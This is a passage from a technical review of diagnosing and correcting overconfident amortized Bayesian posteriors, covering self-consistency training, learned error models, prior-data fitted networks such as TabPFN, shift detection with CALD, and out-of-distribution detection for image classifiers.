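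The discarded information is in the level of the weights. Their average estimates p(x), whose logarithm varies between simulated datasets with a standard deviation of about 7, so a dataset like A lies some 21 standard deviations too low. Comparing the average weight with its values for simulated datasets would amount to the evidence test of Chatha and colleagues, with no second network to train. Li and colleagues' procedure subtracts the largest log weight at the start, for numerical stability, and the level disappears with it. (It would also share that test's alarms over datasets like B.)

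The workflow does much better in case B. If the network extrapolates badly when θ is 6, its draws don't match the exact posterior, k is high, and the workflow switches to MCMC. This returns coverage to the exact posterior's 84% without the user having to respond to an alarm. Posterior SBC could also detect the bad extrapolation, but it would not correct the posterior.

### Self-consistency training on unlabelled real data

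Reweighting repairs one dataset at a time. Mishra, Habermann and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data*, use the same ratio to improve the network itself. Rearranging Bayes' rule gives

p(x) = p(x | θ) p(θ) / p(θ | x)

The left side does not contain θ, so the right side must have the same value for every θ. If one puts the network's density in place of the exact posterior, any variation across θ is a sign of error. The self-consistency loss for a real dataset x* is the variance of the logarithm:

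C(x*) = Var[ log p(x* | θ) + log p(θ) − log q(θ | x*) ], with θ drawn from the network's current posterior

The loss can be computed without knowing the true parameter of x*, so unlabelled real data are enough. Mishra and colleagues also prove that zero loss implies an exact posterior. If the ratio equals some constant A, then q(θ | x) = p(x | θ) p(θ) / A. Since q must integrate to 1, A must be p(x), and q is the posterior. The proof requires the draws to cover the posterior's whole range, so in practice the loss, like k, cannot detect peaks that no draw reaches.

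Mishra and colleagues add this loss to the usual one for simulated pairs. The exact posterior minimises both, so in theory there is no trade-off. They keep the usual loss because self-consistency alone makes early training unstable.

In the running example, this loss is 4.5 for a posterior with twice the correct standard deviation and 0.28 for one with half the correct standard deviation. An imperfectly trained network may therefore tend towards overconfidence. The usual loss favours underconfidence instead, but only on simulated data.

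Their first experiment resembles case B. They estimated ten unknown means, each with prior N(0, 1), using 1,024 simulated datasets and 32 unlabelled ones centred near 3 for training. The ordinary network's posterior shrank to almost zero width when the test data lay at 2 or beyond. With the extra loss, the posterior stayed close to the exact one even at 11, far from both kinds of training data. Four unlabelled datasets were enough for a clear improvement.

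Results on real data were more mixed. Mishra and colleagues modelled yearly changes in air passenger numbers from 15 European countries to the United States and compared the network's posteriors with those from MCMC. The table shows the average Wasserstein distance between the two sets of posteriors for two of the five parameters.

| Countries used in the self-consistency loss | Effect of the previous year's change | Log of the noise level |
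|---|---|---|
| None | 0.161 | 0.304 |
| 4 | 0.070 | 0.282 |
| 8 | 0.054 | 0.170 |
| 15 | 0.009 | 0.011 |

The almost perfect results in the last row come from testing the network on the same 15 datasets it had trained on. The rows for four and eight countries are better evidence of how it performs on new data, and with four countries the noise estimates hardly improved.

The evidence of generalisation was stronger for a model of electrical activity in neurons. The extra loss reduced the error of the posterior predictions on almost all of 1,000 new datasets outside the simulated range. But the "unlabelled" data in that experiment came from the same simulator with a wider range of parameters, so the simulator was correct.

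Self-consistency does not repair a wrong model, and Mishra and colleagues say that their target is still the posterior under the assumed model. In case A, the exact formula already has zero loss on the real readings, so training on them would change nothing.

The method also depends on the likelihood being exact. One can train a second network to approximate a missing likelihood, but two wrong networks may be mutually consistent. If one returns the prior and the other returns a constant likelihood, the ratio is constant and the loss is zero. The usual losses on simulated data rule out this solution where there are simulations, but give less protection elsewhere. Mishra and colleagues found larger errors with a learned likelihood, especially in the posterior's width. For model comparison, *Improving the Accuracy of Amortized Model Comparison with Self-Consistency* (Kucharský, Mishra and Habermann,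 2025) reports better robustness when the likelihood is available, and *Towards Trustworthy Amortized Bayesian Model Comparison* reports only limited gains when it had to be learned.

### Learning an error model from unlabelled data

In *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models*, O'Callaghan, Mandel and Gilmore (2025) tested their own method and self-consistency with a learned likelihood, measuring how often the posteriors covered the true parameters. Their method assumes that each real observation equals a simulated one plus normally distributed error. It estimates the size and correlations of the error by maximizing the probability of the real observations, then retrains the posterior network on simulations with such errors added. The version shown here lets the error depend on θ. All networks used 100,000 simulations, and the last two methods also used 10,000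 unlabelled real observations. A score of zero means coverage matches the stated level on average, and a negative score means overconfidence.

| Task | What the model gets wrong | Ordinary network | With self-consistency | With learned error model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer cells | No cell death in the tumour core | −0.44 | −0.45 | 0.00 |
| Epidemic | No weekend reporting delays | −0.45 | −0.45 | 0.05 |
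| Pendulum | 5% noise assumed, 20% in the data | −0.45 | −0.41 | 0.19 |
| Spectra of stars | Prior only | −0.29 | −0.49 | 0.01 |

The pendulum experiment is a version of case A, so there was little reason to expect self-consistency to help much. The result for the stars is more surprising because self-consistency made the overconfidence worse even though only the prior was wrong, as in case B. The learned likelihood is a plausible cause, since it also had to extrapolate to unfamiliar stars, but the experiment does not rule out other explanations.

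The learned error model avoided overconfidence in all four tasks because it changes the model. In case A, it could add a variance of 3 to each reading, which would give the intervals the correct width. It needs a fair number of observations, and O'Callaghan and colleagues report poor coverage with very few. It also needs an assumption about the kind of error to expect. If every real dataset had θ near 6, a flexible error model might treat the high averages as instrument error and pull the estimates towards the prior, as the spike-and-slab method of Ward and colleagues does.

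### Real cases with known parameters

Some errors cannot be detected from unlabelled data. Suppose the instrument in the running example always reads 0.5 too high. The readings then follow N(θ + 0.5, 1), which the model can reproduce perfectly with a parameter value 0.5 above the true one. The 90% intervals would almost never contain the true θ. A large collection of such datasets would look shifted, but it would look the same if the true values were higher than the prior suggests. Ruhlmann, Arbel and colleagues (2026), in *Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification*, point out more generally that a model can satisfy the standard definition of "well specified" and still give biased estimates of the physical quantity that scientists want.

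Labelled cases are real datasets whose true parameters are known by other means. They expose this error and measure harm directly, because an analyst can count how often the intervals contain the truth. With 20 labelled cases, the analyst could raise an alarm if 15 or fewer of the 90% intervals contain the true value. The table shows how often that would happen with exact posteriors.

| Real data | Coverage of 90% intervals | Alarm from 20 labelled cases |
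|---|---|---|
| Correct model | 90% | 4% |
| Case A | 59% | 96% |
| Case B | 84% | 21% |
| Noise variance 0.25 | 99.9% | Practically never |

No other check so far tracks overconfidence this closely, and this one needs no likelihood, discrepancy function or summary network. It does need the 20 true values. In many sciences these come from controlled experiments or from simulations that take much more computation, and in others nobody can obtain them.

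Ruhlmann and colleagues use between 10 and 1,000 labelled cases to repair the posterior. Their method relies on flow matching, in which a network learns a velocity that carries points gradually from one distribution to another. For each labelled case, with parameter θ₁ and real observation y, training goes as follows:

1. Run the simulator at θ₁ to obtain a simulated counterpart of y.
2. Train a first flow to carry a noisy copy of y to that counterpart.
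3. Give the first flow's current output to the original posterior network, which stays fixed, and draw a parameter θ₀.
4. Train a second flow to carry θ₀ to the true value θ₁.

The second flow's loss is the squared difference between its velocity u and the straight path from start to target:

E ∫₀¹ ‖ u(t, θ_t, y) − (θ₁ − θ₀) ‖² dt, with θ_t = (1 − t)θ₀ + tθ₁

A new observation then passes through the first flow, the posterior network and the second flow, with no label required. The first flow makes real data resemble the simulations the network was trained on, and the second corrects the remaining error, whether it comes from the simulator, the prior or the network. Because the second flow starts from the simulation-trained posterior, it has a small correction to learn, so a few labelled cases can be enough.

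The tests included a Gaussian model, a pendulum whose simulator left out friction, and two physical devices. On one device, the task was to infer the angle of a hatch in a wind tunnel from air pressure. On the other, it was to infer the colour of a light source and the effect of polarizing filters from camera images. A network trained only on the labelled cases failed on the pendulum and the images, even with 1,000 labelled cases. The repaired posteriors were generally closer to the truth than those of all three competing methods, and on the two devices the advantage was largest when there were few labelled cases.

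Accuracy and calibration did not improve together, however. Ruhlmann and colleagues also ran SBC on real labelled pairs, which, unlike ordinary SBC, can detect a wrong model. Their method became better calibrated as the number of labelled cases grew. With few cases in the Gaussian task, a rival method, RoPE, had more uniform ranks, but its posteriors were too wide to be of much use. A repair based on ten cases may therefore improve the estimates before it makes the stated uncertainty reliable.

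The repair also works only for observations from the process that produced the labelled cases. If an instrument is calibrated on values of θ between −2 and 2 and later used where θ is 6, both flows have to extrapolate, and an exact likelihood would again be the better safeguard.

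## What the checks require, and the case of tabular foundation models

These checks came from scientific modelling, where an analyst usually has a prior and a simulator. Other predictors lack some or all of what the checks need. In the table below, evaluating a likelihood means computing p(x | θ) as a number, and drawing a latent parameter means sampling θ from the predictor's own posterior. A prior-data fitted network, or PFN, is a transformer (the architecture behind language models) that developers train on synthetic tables and then apply to real ones.

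| System | Sample from the prior | Simulate data | Evaluate a likelihood | Draw a latent parameter | Test a whole dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with explicit likelihood | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Simulator-only model | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| PFN | Yes, if its generator is public | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Image classifier | No | No | No | No | Only if inputs arrive in batches |
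| Language model | No | Only from its own predictions | No, only token probabilities | No | Yes, as examples in a prompt |

A model with an explicit likelihood permits every check. Without the likelihood, an analyst can't use importance weights, MCMC or exact self-consistency training, but can still use simulation-based calibration, posterior predictive checks and tests on summaries. With a PFN, the analyst can still test calibration on synthetic tables, though by ranking labels instead of parameters, and can compare real tables with synthetic ones. An image classifier has neither a prior nor a simulator, which leaves mainly tests for unusual inputs. A language model can continue a list of examples in its prompt, which allows a form of predictive check. Checks against labelled cases work for all five systems, and a label for a photograph or a loan is often easier to get than the true value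 of a physical parameter.

### How a PFN learns to predict

A PFN receives a table of labelled rows, called the context, and an unlabelled row, called the query. It returns a distribution over the query's label in one pass, without changing its weights. The best-known PFNs are TabPFN and TabICL. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) reports that such networks outperform gradient-boosted trees, the previous standard for tabular data.

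The prior of a PFN is a program that generates datasets. It first draws a task, typically a structural causal model, which is a random graph of variables linked by random functions. It then feeds noise through the graph and uses some of the variables as features and one as the label. Training on millions of these tables minimises

L(q) = E[ −log q(y | x, D) ]

where D is the context and x and y are the query's features and label. This is the loss of neural posterior estimation with y in place of θ, so the minimum is again an exact Bayesian answer, here the posterior predictive distribution

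π(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, task) p(task | D, x) d(task)

The exact answer averages over all the tasks that could have produced the table, but the network outputs only the label's distribution.

Nobody can compute the likelihood of a table under one of these tasks, for reasons that Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026) give in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* Some variables in the graph are hidden, turning numbers into categories makes the likelihood jump or vanish, and the number of unknowns changes with the graph. TabICL's generator also discards tables that fail a test of predictability. Pareto k and self-consistency training therefore can't be used with the priors that these models use in practice.

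A PFN can also serve as an ordinary posterior estimator if its context is filled with simulated pairs from a scientific model, with the simulated data as features and a parameter as the label. *Pre-trained Tabular Foundation Models as Versatile Summary Networks for Neural Posterior Estimation* (Pickens, Gohel and Satya, 2026) compares two versions of this with a conventional network. The first uses TabPFN to estimate one parameter at a time, given the previous ones, and had the most accurate joint posterior on 11 of 17 tasks with 10,000 simulations. The second uses TabPFN as a fixed summary network. Its summaries often preserved the distribution of each parameter, but the posteriors based on them could still get the dependence between parameters wrong, so they should be checked with a joint test such as expected coverage.

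### Calibration tests without a parameter

Simulation-based calibration can be applied to a PFN that predicts labels by ranking a hidden label instead of a parameter. One draws a task from the prior, generates a context D and one query with features x and hidden label y*, and ranks y* among labels drawn from q(y | x, D). An exact PFN gives uniform ranks for the same reason an exact posterior does. For class labels, the corresponding test checks whether classes assigned 80% probability are correct 80% of the time. Each table should contribute only one query, because rows from the same task are not independent.

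As before, a network that always returns the overall distribution of labels passes the check, but ranking a quantity that depends on the data can expose it. For numerical labels centred on zero, one quantity that would work is y multiplied by the sign of a simple regression's prediction.

A PFN trained on a wrong prior also passes a rank check on synthetic data. Suppose a PFN learns the running example exactly, with 100 past readings as the context and the next reading as the label. In case A, where the instrument is noisier than the prior allows, its 90% intervals contain the next reading 59% of the time, although its ranks on synthetic data are uniform. In case B, where θ is 6, they contain it 90% of the time, because the error of 0.06 in the mean is small compared with a single reading's standard deviation of 1. A surprising parameter therefore harms predictions of data even less than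 it harms estimates of θ.

PFN users have an advantage over most scientists here because their context consists of real cases with known labels. They can hide 20 of the 100 readings, predict them from the other 80, and count how many fall inside their predicted 90% intervals. This test detects case A as reliably as the earlier test with 20 known parameters. It requires no retraining, but it works only if later queries come from the same process as the context.

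### Prior, context and amortization error

Hülskamp and colleagues compare a PFN with an oracle that knows the true labelling rule of every real task. They split the PFN's additional log loss into

excess loss = G + w(A + C + T) + (1 − w)O

where w is the share of real tasks that the prior could produce if one changed only how often each task occurs. The other terms are:

- A, the amortization error, is the average KL divergence between the exact posterior predictive distribution and the network's, on tables from the prior.
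- C, the context error, is what even an exact predictor loses because the table has a limited number of rows.
- G is the gap between the real tasks and the closest tasks in the prior.
- T is positive if the real tasks are ones on which the PFN does worse than average, and negative if they are ones on which it does better.
- O is the PFN's loss on tasks outside the prior, relative to the closest task in the prior. It can be negative if the network generalises beyond its training.

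G, T and O together make up the prior error, which Hülskamp and colleagues identify with the simulation gap studied by Schmitt and colleagues. The error terms match the two failures of amortized inference closely but not exactly. G measures misspecification of the labelling rule. A covers only the network's errors on familiar tables, so errors from extrapolation appear in T and O. The context error is not a failure, since a good predictor reports the uncertainty that comes from having few rows.

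None of these terms shows whether the predictor is overconfident. The next table gives G, in natural-log units, for a PFN that has learned the running example exactly.

| | Case A | Case B | Quiet instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap G to the closest task in the prior | 0.81 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Coverage of 90% intervals for the next reading | 59% | 90% | 99.9% |

G is well above zero for the quiet instrument, whose intervals are too wide.

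To measure the amortization error, Hülskamp and colleagues needed a prior with a computable likelihood. They drew labels from small random neural networks, generated features either from a normal distribution or with TabICL's own generator, and trained PFNs on the resulting data. They ran 24 MCMC chains per task as a reference. The PFNs came very close to this reference for contexts of 4 to 4,096 rows. The remaining error was concentrated near the class boundary. For contexts of 1,024 rows or more, a tenth of the inputs accounted for over 80% of it.

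A calibration test on synthetic tables would have largely missed this error. With 4,096 rows, the PFN's prediction lay outside the range of all 24 chains for over a third of the inputs, and it was too cautious where it should have been confident. Yet its calibration slope stayed within 0.03 of 1, the value for a predictor that is neither overconfident nor underconfident on average.

The PFN's error grew when the inputs became unusual. Hülskamp and colleagues multiplied normally distributed features by 1.5, 2 and 3, but kept drawing the labelling networks from the prior. For every context of 64 rows or more, the gap between the PFN and the MCMC reference widened as the scale increased. The exact answer remained well defined and MCMC could still approximate it, so the growing gap came from the PFN. A network may suffer the same kind of failure in case B.

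The priors used in practice have no reference to compare against, but PFNs that differ only in their random seeds and synthetic data can be compared with each other. Their average amortization error is the error of their averaged prediction plus a part that averaging removes. Disagreement between the networks measures the second part without labels. In small models, more training data reduced this part only up to about 10,000 synthetic datasets. Beyond that, the share of real test rows on which two TabICL networks predicted different classes fell only from 9.1% to 7.6%. Averaging several networks improved their log predictive density by 1.7% to 3.1%.

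Disagreement between the networks was higher on real datasets whose structure the prior does not generate, so it might serve as a warning. But it can't reveal an error that all the networks share. In case A, any number of well-trained networks would agree on intervals half as wide as they should be.

### Query features that change the task posterior

In the formula for π, the distribution over tasks depends on the query's features x as well as on the context. Kobialka, Hülskamp and colleagues (2026) point out in *Characterizing the Separability Gap in Prior-Data Fitted Networks* that earlier work had mostly assumed it depends only on the context. That assumption holds if the prior is separable, meaning that it draws the feature distribution and the labelling rule independently. Otherwise, a query's features are evidence about the labelling rule.

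Their example has two clusters of points, one per class, with unknown centres. The context contains many points from class 0 and few from class 1, so the centre of class 1 is much less certain. A query far from both clusters is unlikely to belong to class 0, whose location is well known, and using this fact raises the probability of class 1. If π̄ is the prediction that ignores this evidence, the difference is

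π(y | x, D) − π̄(y | x, D) = Cov( p(y | x), p(x) ) / m(x | D)

The covariance is over tasks drawn from the posterior given the context alone, and m(x | D) is the average of p(x) over those tasks. The difference is positive when the tasks that make these features likely also make the label likely.

Common PFN priors are not separable. A random causal graph generates features and labels together, and Kobialka and colleagues prove that the two are dependent even in a simple linear case. Mixing two separable priors also breaks separability unless they share either their feature distributions or labelling rules. TabPFN's original prior was an equal mixture of two generators, and TabICL's first version used a 70/30 mixture.

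Trained networks learn to use the query's features. Kobialka and colleagues trained TabICL on a cluster prior simple enough for both predictions to be computed exactly. With two context rows, the difference between the network's prediction and π̄ matched the formula. The predictions of a control network, trained on query labels from a freshly drawn task, stayed close to π̄.

If the prior contains the true task, the difference disappears for typical queries as the context grows. Under misspecification, both predictions can converge to the wrong labelling rule. With enough rows, the posterior settles on the task that minimises

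KL(features) + KL(labels given features)

and a task may win because it describes the features well, even though it predicts the labels badly. Kobialka and colleagues prove that the resulting loss can be arbitrarily large, whereas a separable prior always leads to the best labelling rule it contains.

To see how this produces overconfidence, suppose the prior contains only two tasks. In the first, the feature follows N(0, 1) and the label is 1 half the time. In the second, the feature follows N(2, 1) and the label is 1 in 90% of cases. In the real data, the feature follows N(2, 1) but the label is 1 half the time. The real data diverge from the first task by 2 in the features and 0 in the labels, and from the second by 0 in the features and 0.51 in the labels, so the posterior concentrates on the second. After a few dozen rows, an exact PFN gives a probability of 90% to an event that happens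 half the time, and more rows only increase the posterior probability of the wrong task. A separable prior built from the same feature and label distributions would also contain the correct combination, and its posterior would concentrate on that instead.

A mismatch in the features alone can therefore harm even an exact PFN, so the problem isn't just extrapolation. The favourable measurements by Hülskamp and colleagues don't cover this effect, because they drew features and labelling networks independently in their test prior.

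### Detecting harmful shift in PFNs

One response to an error in the prior is to use a broader prior. Drift-Resilient TabPFN, for example, learned from synthetic tasks that change over time. When Nguyen and colleagues tested it on 15 shifted datasets, it was on average 1.4 percentage points less accurate on the shifted data than the standard version. Every accuracy drop that had exceeded their threshold for harm still exceeded it.

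They propose an alarm instead, for queries that no longer come from the same process as the context. Their method is called CALD, for calibrated anchor-loss disagreement. Besides the context, it needs a labelled "anchor" of 128 rows from the same source. It tests unlabelled queries in batches of 128:

1. Record the class that the PFN predicts for each row in the batch.
2. Train the network's last layers for 50 steps to predict the anchor's true labels and, at the same time, to contradict the recorded predictions on the batch.
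3. Record the anchor loss, which is the average of −log q over the anchor's true labels.
4. Beforehand, do the same with 50 batches known to be free of shift, resetting the network each time.
5. Raise an alarm if the new batch's anchor loss is below the 5th percentile of those 50 values.

It may seem odd that a low loss triggers the alarm. If g_a and g_e are the gradients of the anchor term and the disagreement term, a training step of size η changes the anchor loss by approximately

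−η( ‖g_a‖² + g_a · g_e )

On familiar rows, contradicting the predictions conflicts with fitting the anchor's labels, so g_a · g_e is strongly negative and the anchor loss stays high. On unfamiliar rows, the two goals conflict less and the loss falls. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the disagreement term, detection dropped to chance on all five datasets they tried.

The loss provably falls when the shift is extreme enough, but none of the ten datasets checked met the proof's condition. The predicted difference in interference did appear in direct measurements on nine of the ten. A separate guarantee limits the false alarm rate to 7% when there is no shift and the user fixes all settings in advance. The measured average rates were between 6.4% and 6.8%.

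The main experiment compared CALD with 15 other detectors on 14 datasets. Seven datasets were ordinary tables, and the other seven were images or texts that a separate network had converted to numbers. Nguyen and colleagues called a shift harmful if TabPFN's accuracy fell by more than 4.8 points, a threshold that allows for sampling noise. The table shows how often each method raised an alarm. The last two columns are baselines. One uses the PFN's highest class probability, and the other uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between its internal features for the context and those for the batch.

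| Dataset and shift | Change in accuracy, points | CALD, TabPFN | CALD, TabICL | Highest probability | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Benign** | | | | | |
| Adult income, men to women | +9.5 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Diabetes, emergency to elective admissions | +2.3 | 92% | 100% | 36% | 100% |
| Amazon reviews, new reviewers | −1.5 | 8% | 13% | 22% | 34% |
| Credit default, university to graduate school | −2.8 | 100% | 24% | 45% | 100% |
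| Census income, another US state | −3.1 | 2% | 58% | 47% | 100% |
| Bank marketing, before to after Lehman's collapse | −4.4 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| CelebA faces, reversed link of hair colour and gender | −4.5 | 73% | 3% | 37% | 46% |
| **Harmful** | | | | | |
| Online comments, mentions of identity groups | −7.4 | 100% | 99% | 100% | 91% |
| Camelyon17 tissue images, new hospital | −8.9 | 19% | 100% | 97% | 100% |
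| Waterbirds, unusual backgrounds | −11.6 | 46% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 images, newly collected | −12.4 | 100% | 99% | 96% | 68% |
| Heart disease, new hospital | −15.5 | 71% | 71% | 74% | 100% |
| PACS, photographs to artwork | −27.9 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Forest cover, low to high elevation | −83.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The MMD column gives the results of applying a summary-space test to a PFN. The test detected 94% of harmful batches on average, but also flagged 83% of benign ones. CALD with TabICL detected 95% of harmful batches and flagged 43% of benign ones. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that no baseline balances detection and false alarms as well as CALD.

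However, CALD's advantage over the simplest baseline is doubtful. The highest class probability also detected 95% of harmful batches, and it flagged 55% of benign ones. The whole difference comes from the Adult dataset. The anchor loss separated the two groups there perfectly, but in the wrong direction. It rose for women, and the test raises an alarm only when the loss falls. CALD therefore avoided false alarms because its signal was reversed, not because it identified the shift as harmless. The signal was also reversed for TabPFN on census income and TabICL on CelebA, two of the other cases with few false alarms.

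The size of the signal did not track the loss of accuracy either. With TabPFN, the gap in anchor loss was 0.35 for the diabetes data, where accuracy improved, and 0.07 for the tissue images, where accuracy fell by nearly nine points. Whether a shift lowers accuracy depends on whether it moves cases to where the model makes mistakes, and unlabelled inputs alone are not enough to determine that.

The rates in the table also depend on a learning rate that Nguyen and colleagues chose for each dataset using known shifted data. A user would not have such data, and the false-alarm guarantee doesn't cover this choice. With one fixed learning rate, average performance hardly changed, but TabPFN's detection rate rose from 19% to 100% on the tissue images, and fell from 100% to 37% on PACS and from 71% to 29% on heart disease.

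For this fixed setting, Nguyen and colleagues tried a second signal, the drop in the PFN's average confidence from the anchor to the batch. They propose raising an alarm only if both signals agree. The averages below include a second version of the tissue images.

| Signal | Alarms on harmful shifts | Alarms on benign shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor loss | 80% | 50% |
| Drop in confidence | 97% | 24% |
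| Both together | 77% | 17% |

The drop in confidence alone did better than the anchor loss on both counts, and it needs no extra training. CALD's 50 steps take 8.4 seconds per batch with TabPFN on a high-end GPU, but ten steps are enough for most datasets.

Even so, a drop in confidence is the wrong signal for overconfidence. If a PFN's confidence falls in step with its accuracy, its stated uncertainty is still right and already warns the user. The dangerous case is a PFN that stays confident while its accuracy falls, and a check that looks for a drop in confidence would miss it. Nguyen and colleagues, who define harm as lost accuracy and leave miscalibration out of scope, acknowledge that an overconfident model would suppress true alarms.

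CALD has a related limit, which they demonstrated by changing the labels of test batches but not the features. Accuracy fell by between 52 and 98 points, but on nine of ten datasets, CALD separated these batches from unchanged ones no better than it separated two sets of unchanged batches. The exception was the forest data, where the procedure had also slightly altered the mix of features. For the same reason, CALD would miss a real counterpart of case A in which the labels became noisier after deployment and the features stayed the same.

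## Classifiers: detecting unusual inputs is not detecting overconfidence

An image classifier turns an input x into class probabilities p(y | x). It can't generate images, so a predictive check has no simulated images to compare with the real input. Inputs also often arrive one at a time, which rules out tests on a whole dataset.

In the running example, an analyst with 100 readings can use their spread to detect case A, where the noise variance is 4 instead of 1, practically every time. A single reading has no spread, so the analyst can only check whether its value is unusual. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate flags readings beyond ±2.77. It flags 22% of readings in case A and 99.9% in case B, where the model is right and θ is 6.

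The search for unusual inputs is called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. Most methods score each input and flag those with scores beyond a threshold. The usual performance measure is the AUROC, the probability that a random unusual input gets a more extreme score than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is chance. Another measure, called the miss rate below, is the share of unusual inputs that go unflagged when the threshold lets 95% of familiar inputs go unflagged.

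### Four kinds of score

- **Maximum softmax probability.** The softmax function converts the network's raw class scores, called logits, into probabilities. A low value for the largest probability counts as a sign of an unusual input.
- **Distance in feature space.** The features are the values in the layer just before the logits, and correspond to the summary vector of an amortized estimator. A common score is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class centre.
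- **Density.** A generative model trained on the inputs alone estimates p(x), and low values are suspicious.
- **Ensembles.** Several separately trained networks classify the same input, and disagreement between them suggests that it is unfamiliar.

The logits are a linear function of the features. *CORE* (2026) points out that scores based on logits therefore miss any unusual input that the network classifies confidently. It proposes combining confidence with a score for the part of the features that the logits ignore.

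### Features that do not show the difference

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that adjusting the score cannot fix the basic problem. A classifier trained only on familiar classes learns what separates those classes from each other, which may not separate them from other inputs.

Li, Lu and colleagues measured the problem on four networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The unusual images came from ImageNet-OOD (photographs of other classes), Textures and iNaturalist (plants and animals). For each network and dataset, they trained a linear "oracle" classifier to separate the features of familiar and unusual images, using examples of both, whereas a real detector has no examples of the unusual images. Even the oracle made errors on the harder datasets, and the researchers treat one minus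 its AUROC as an error that no method based on those features can avoid. This bound is approximate, because a linear oracle limits only linear scores and the Mahalanobis distance is not linear.

Real detectors did worse than the oracle, mainly because most features are irrelevant to the difference between ordinary and unusual images and add noise to the distance. When Li, Lu and colleagues kept only the most useful 32 to 256 principal components (the directions in which the features vary most), the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But they needed the unusual images to choose those components, and the 32 that helped with ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) also notes that there is no general theoretical guarantee that a rule fitted to one kind of unusual input will work on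 another.

A small experiment shows the problem most clearly. A network learned to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, and was then given pictures of dogs. The training task had not required it to learn how cats differ from dogs. Its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537.

The amortized network with two summaries failed for the same reason. Its summaries were sufficient for estimating the means, so they omitted the noise level. In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this for classifiers. They divide an input into features that determine its class and independent features that show its domain, such as whether it is an X-ray. If all training images come from one domain, the domain features don't help predict the label, so a network that compresses its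 input as far as the task allows will discard them completely.

Real networks compress less than this, but the effect can still be large. Yang and colleagues report that detectors on networks trained on medical images missed 53% of handwritten digits. Their fix first checks the domain with a separate network, trained on varied images and not adapted to the task, and then uses an ordinary detector to look for new classes. The general-purpose features alone missed only 0.9% of images from other domains, but 79.7% of new classes within the domain. This is the same remedy as computing extra summaries that only the test uses, and it also works only if the extra features capture the shift.

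### Uncertainty about the label

Scores based on class probabilities can also mislead, because a classifier can be unsure about a familiar input or confident about an unfamiliar one. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so a good classifier should spread its probability over several labels. Li, Lu and colleagues found that logit-based scores separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Conversely, a network trained on cars and trucks confidently classified dogs as trucks. Across 14 larger networks and three unusual datasets, the maximum softmax probability had an average miss rate of 66.5%.

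Missing an unusual input is not always harmful. Another test used a language network that judges whether one sentence follows from another. The miss rate was about 95% on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs based on image captions. But SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data, so the network may have answered most of those questions correctly, with justified confidence, and the miss rate doesn't show whether it did.

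Density scores do not use labels, but a worse density model can be a better detector. In an example from the same paper, familiar inputs follow N(0, 1) and unusual ones follow N(2, 1). The exact density of the familiar inputs ranks inputs by their distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. A badly wrong model centred far to the left ranks them by x itself, which gives an AUROC of 0.92. This can happen because detection depends on the ratio p(x | unusual) / p(x), and a density model provides only the denominator. Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, rightly defend this likelihood ratio as a principled score, but its numerator requires someone to specify what unusual inputs look like, much as a predictive check requires a discrepancy function.

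### Scale, ensembles and outlier exposure

Larger networks help. In the tests by Li, Lu and colleagues, the miss rate of the maximum softmax probability on ImageNet-OOD was 77% for ResNet-50, a standard network, and 56% for a much larger one trained on internet-scale data. But even with the largest network's features, the oracle's error was over 5%, and the best practical score did much worse than the oracle.

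They argue that ensembles get worse at detecting unusual inputs as training data accumulate. Disagreement between networks reflects uncertainty about the weights, which shrinks with more familiar data even though dogs remain just as unfamiliar. In their demonstration, a Bayesian final layer got worse at detecting unusual images as its training set grew, until it was little better than a single network. This is convincing for one linear layer, whose weights the data eventually determine. But deep networks are more flexible, and networks that agree on every familiar image may still disagree on unfamiliar ones, so the demonstration doesn't show that ensembles of them must fail.

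Outlier exposure trains the classifier to spread its probability evenly over all classes on a set of unusual images. This improved detection on most datasets of new classes, but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the training outliers. It also reduced classification accuracy by more than 10% on altered pictures of familiar classes, such as blurred or noisy ones. For a user who needs the classifier to handle such pictures, that drop would be worse than an occasional missed outlier.

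Adding an "unknown" class had similar limits. One network was trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the unknown class. It recognised bottles and cans as unknown, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to the porcupines.

### What defenders of these detectors can say

Some reported failures come from the benchmarks. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found a benchmark that counted one of the training classes as unusual, and correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. The paper presents its finding as complementary to this criticism. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) reports that cleaning 11 older datasets reduced the average miss rate from 22.6% to 12.2%. However, cleaner data do not remove the difficulty, since the best of 21 detectors had a miss rate of 64.4% on the new benchmark that paper introduces.

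The better defence of these detectors is that they are useful when inputs come from new classes. Every answer is then wrong, and any confident answer is overconfident. A detector that catches even half of these inputs prevents errors, whether or not it measures what its designers intended. This defence doesn't apply when the classes stay the same and only their appearance changes, because the classifier may still be right.

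Evidence from materials science suggests that detector scores are poor guides to error there. *MOOD* (2026) tested them on networks that predict the properties of materials. Distance-based detectors had an average AUROC of 0.553, even with the best one for each setting chosen after testing. Using detector scores to decide when not to predict achieved at most 37% of the improvement that perfect knowledge of the errors would have allowed.

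### Two worlds with the same inputs

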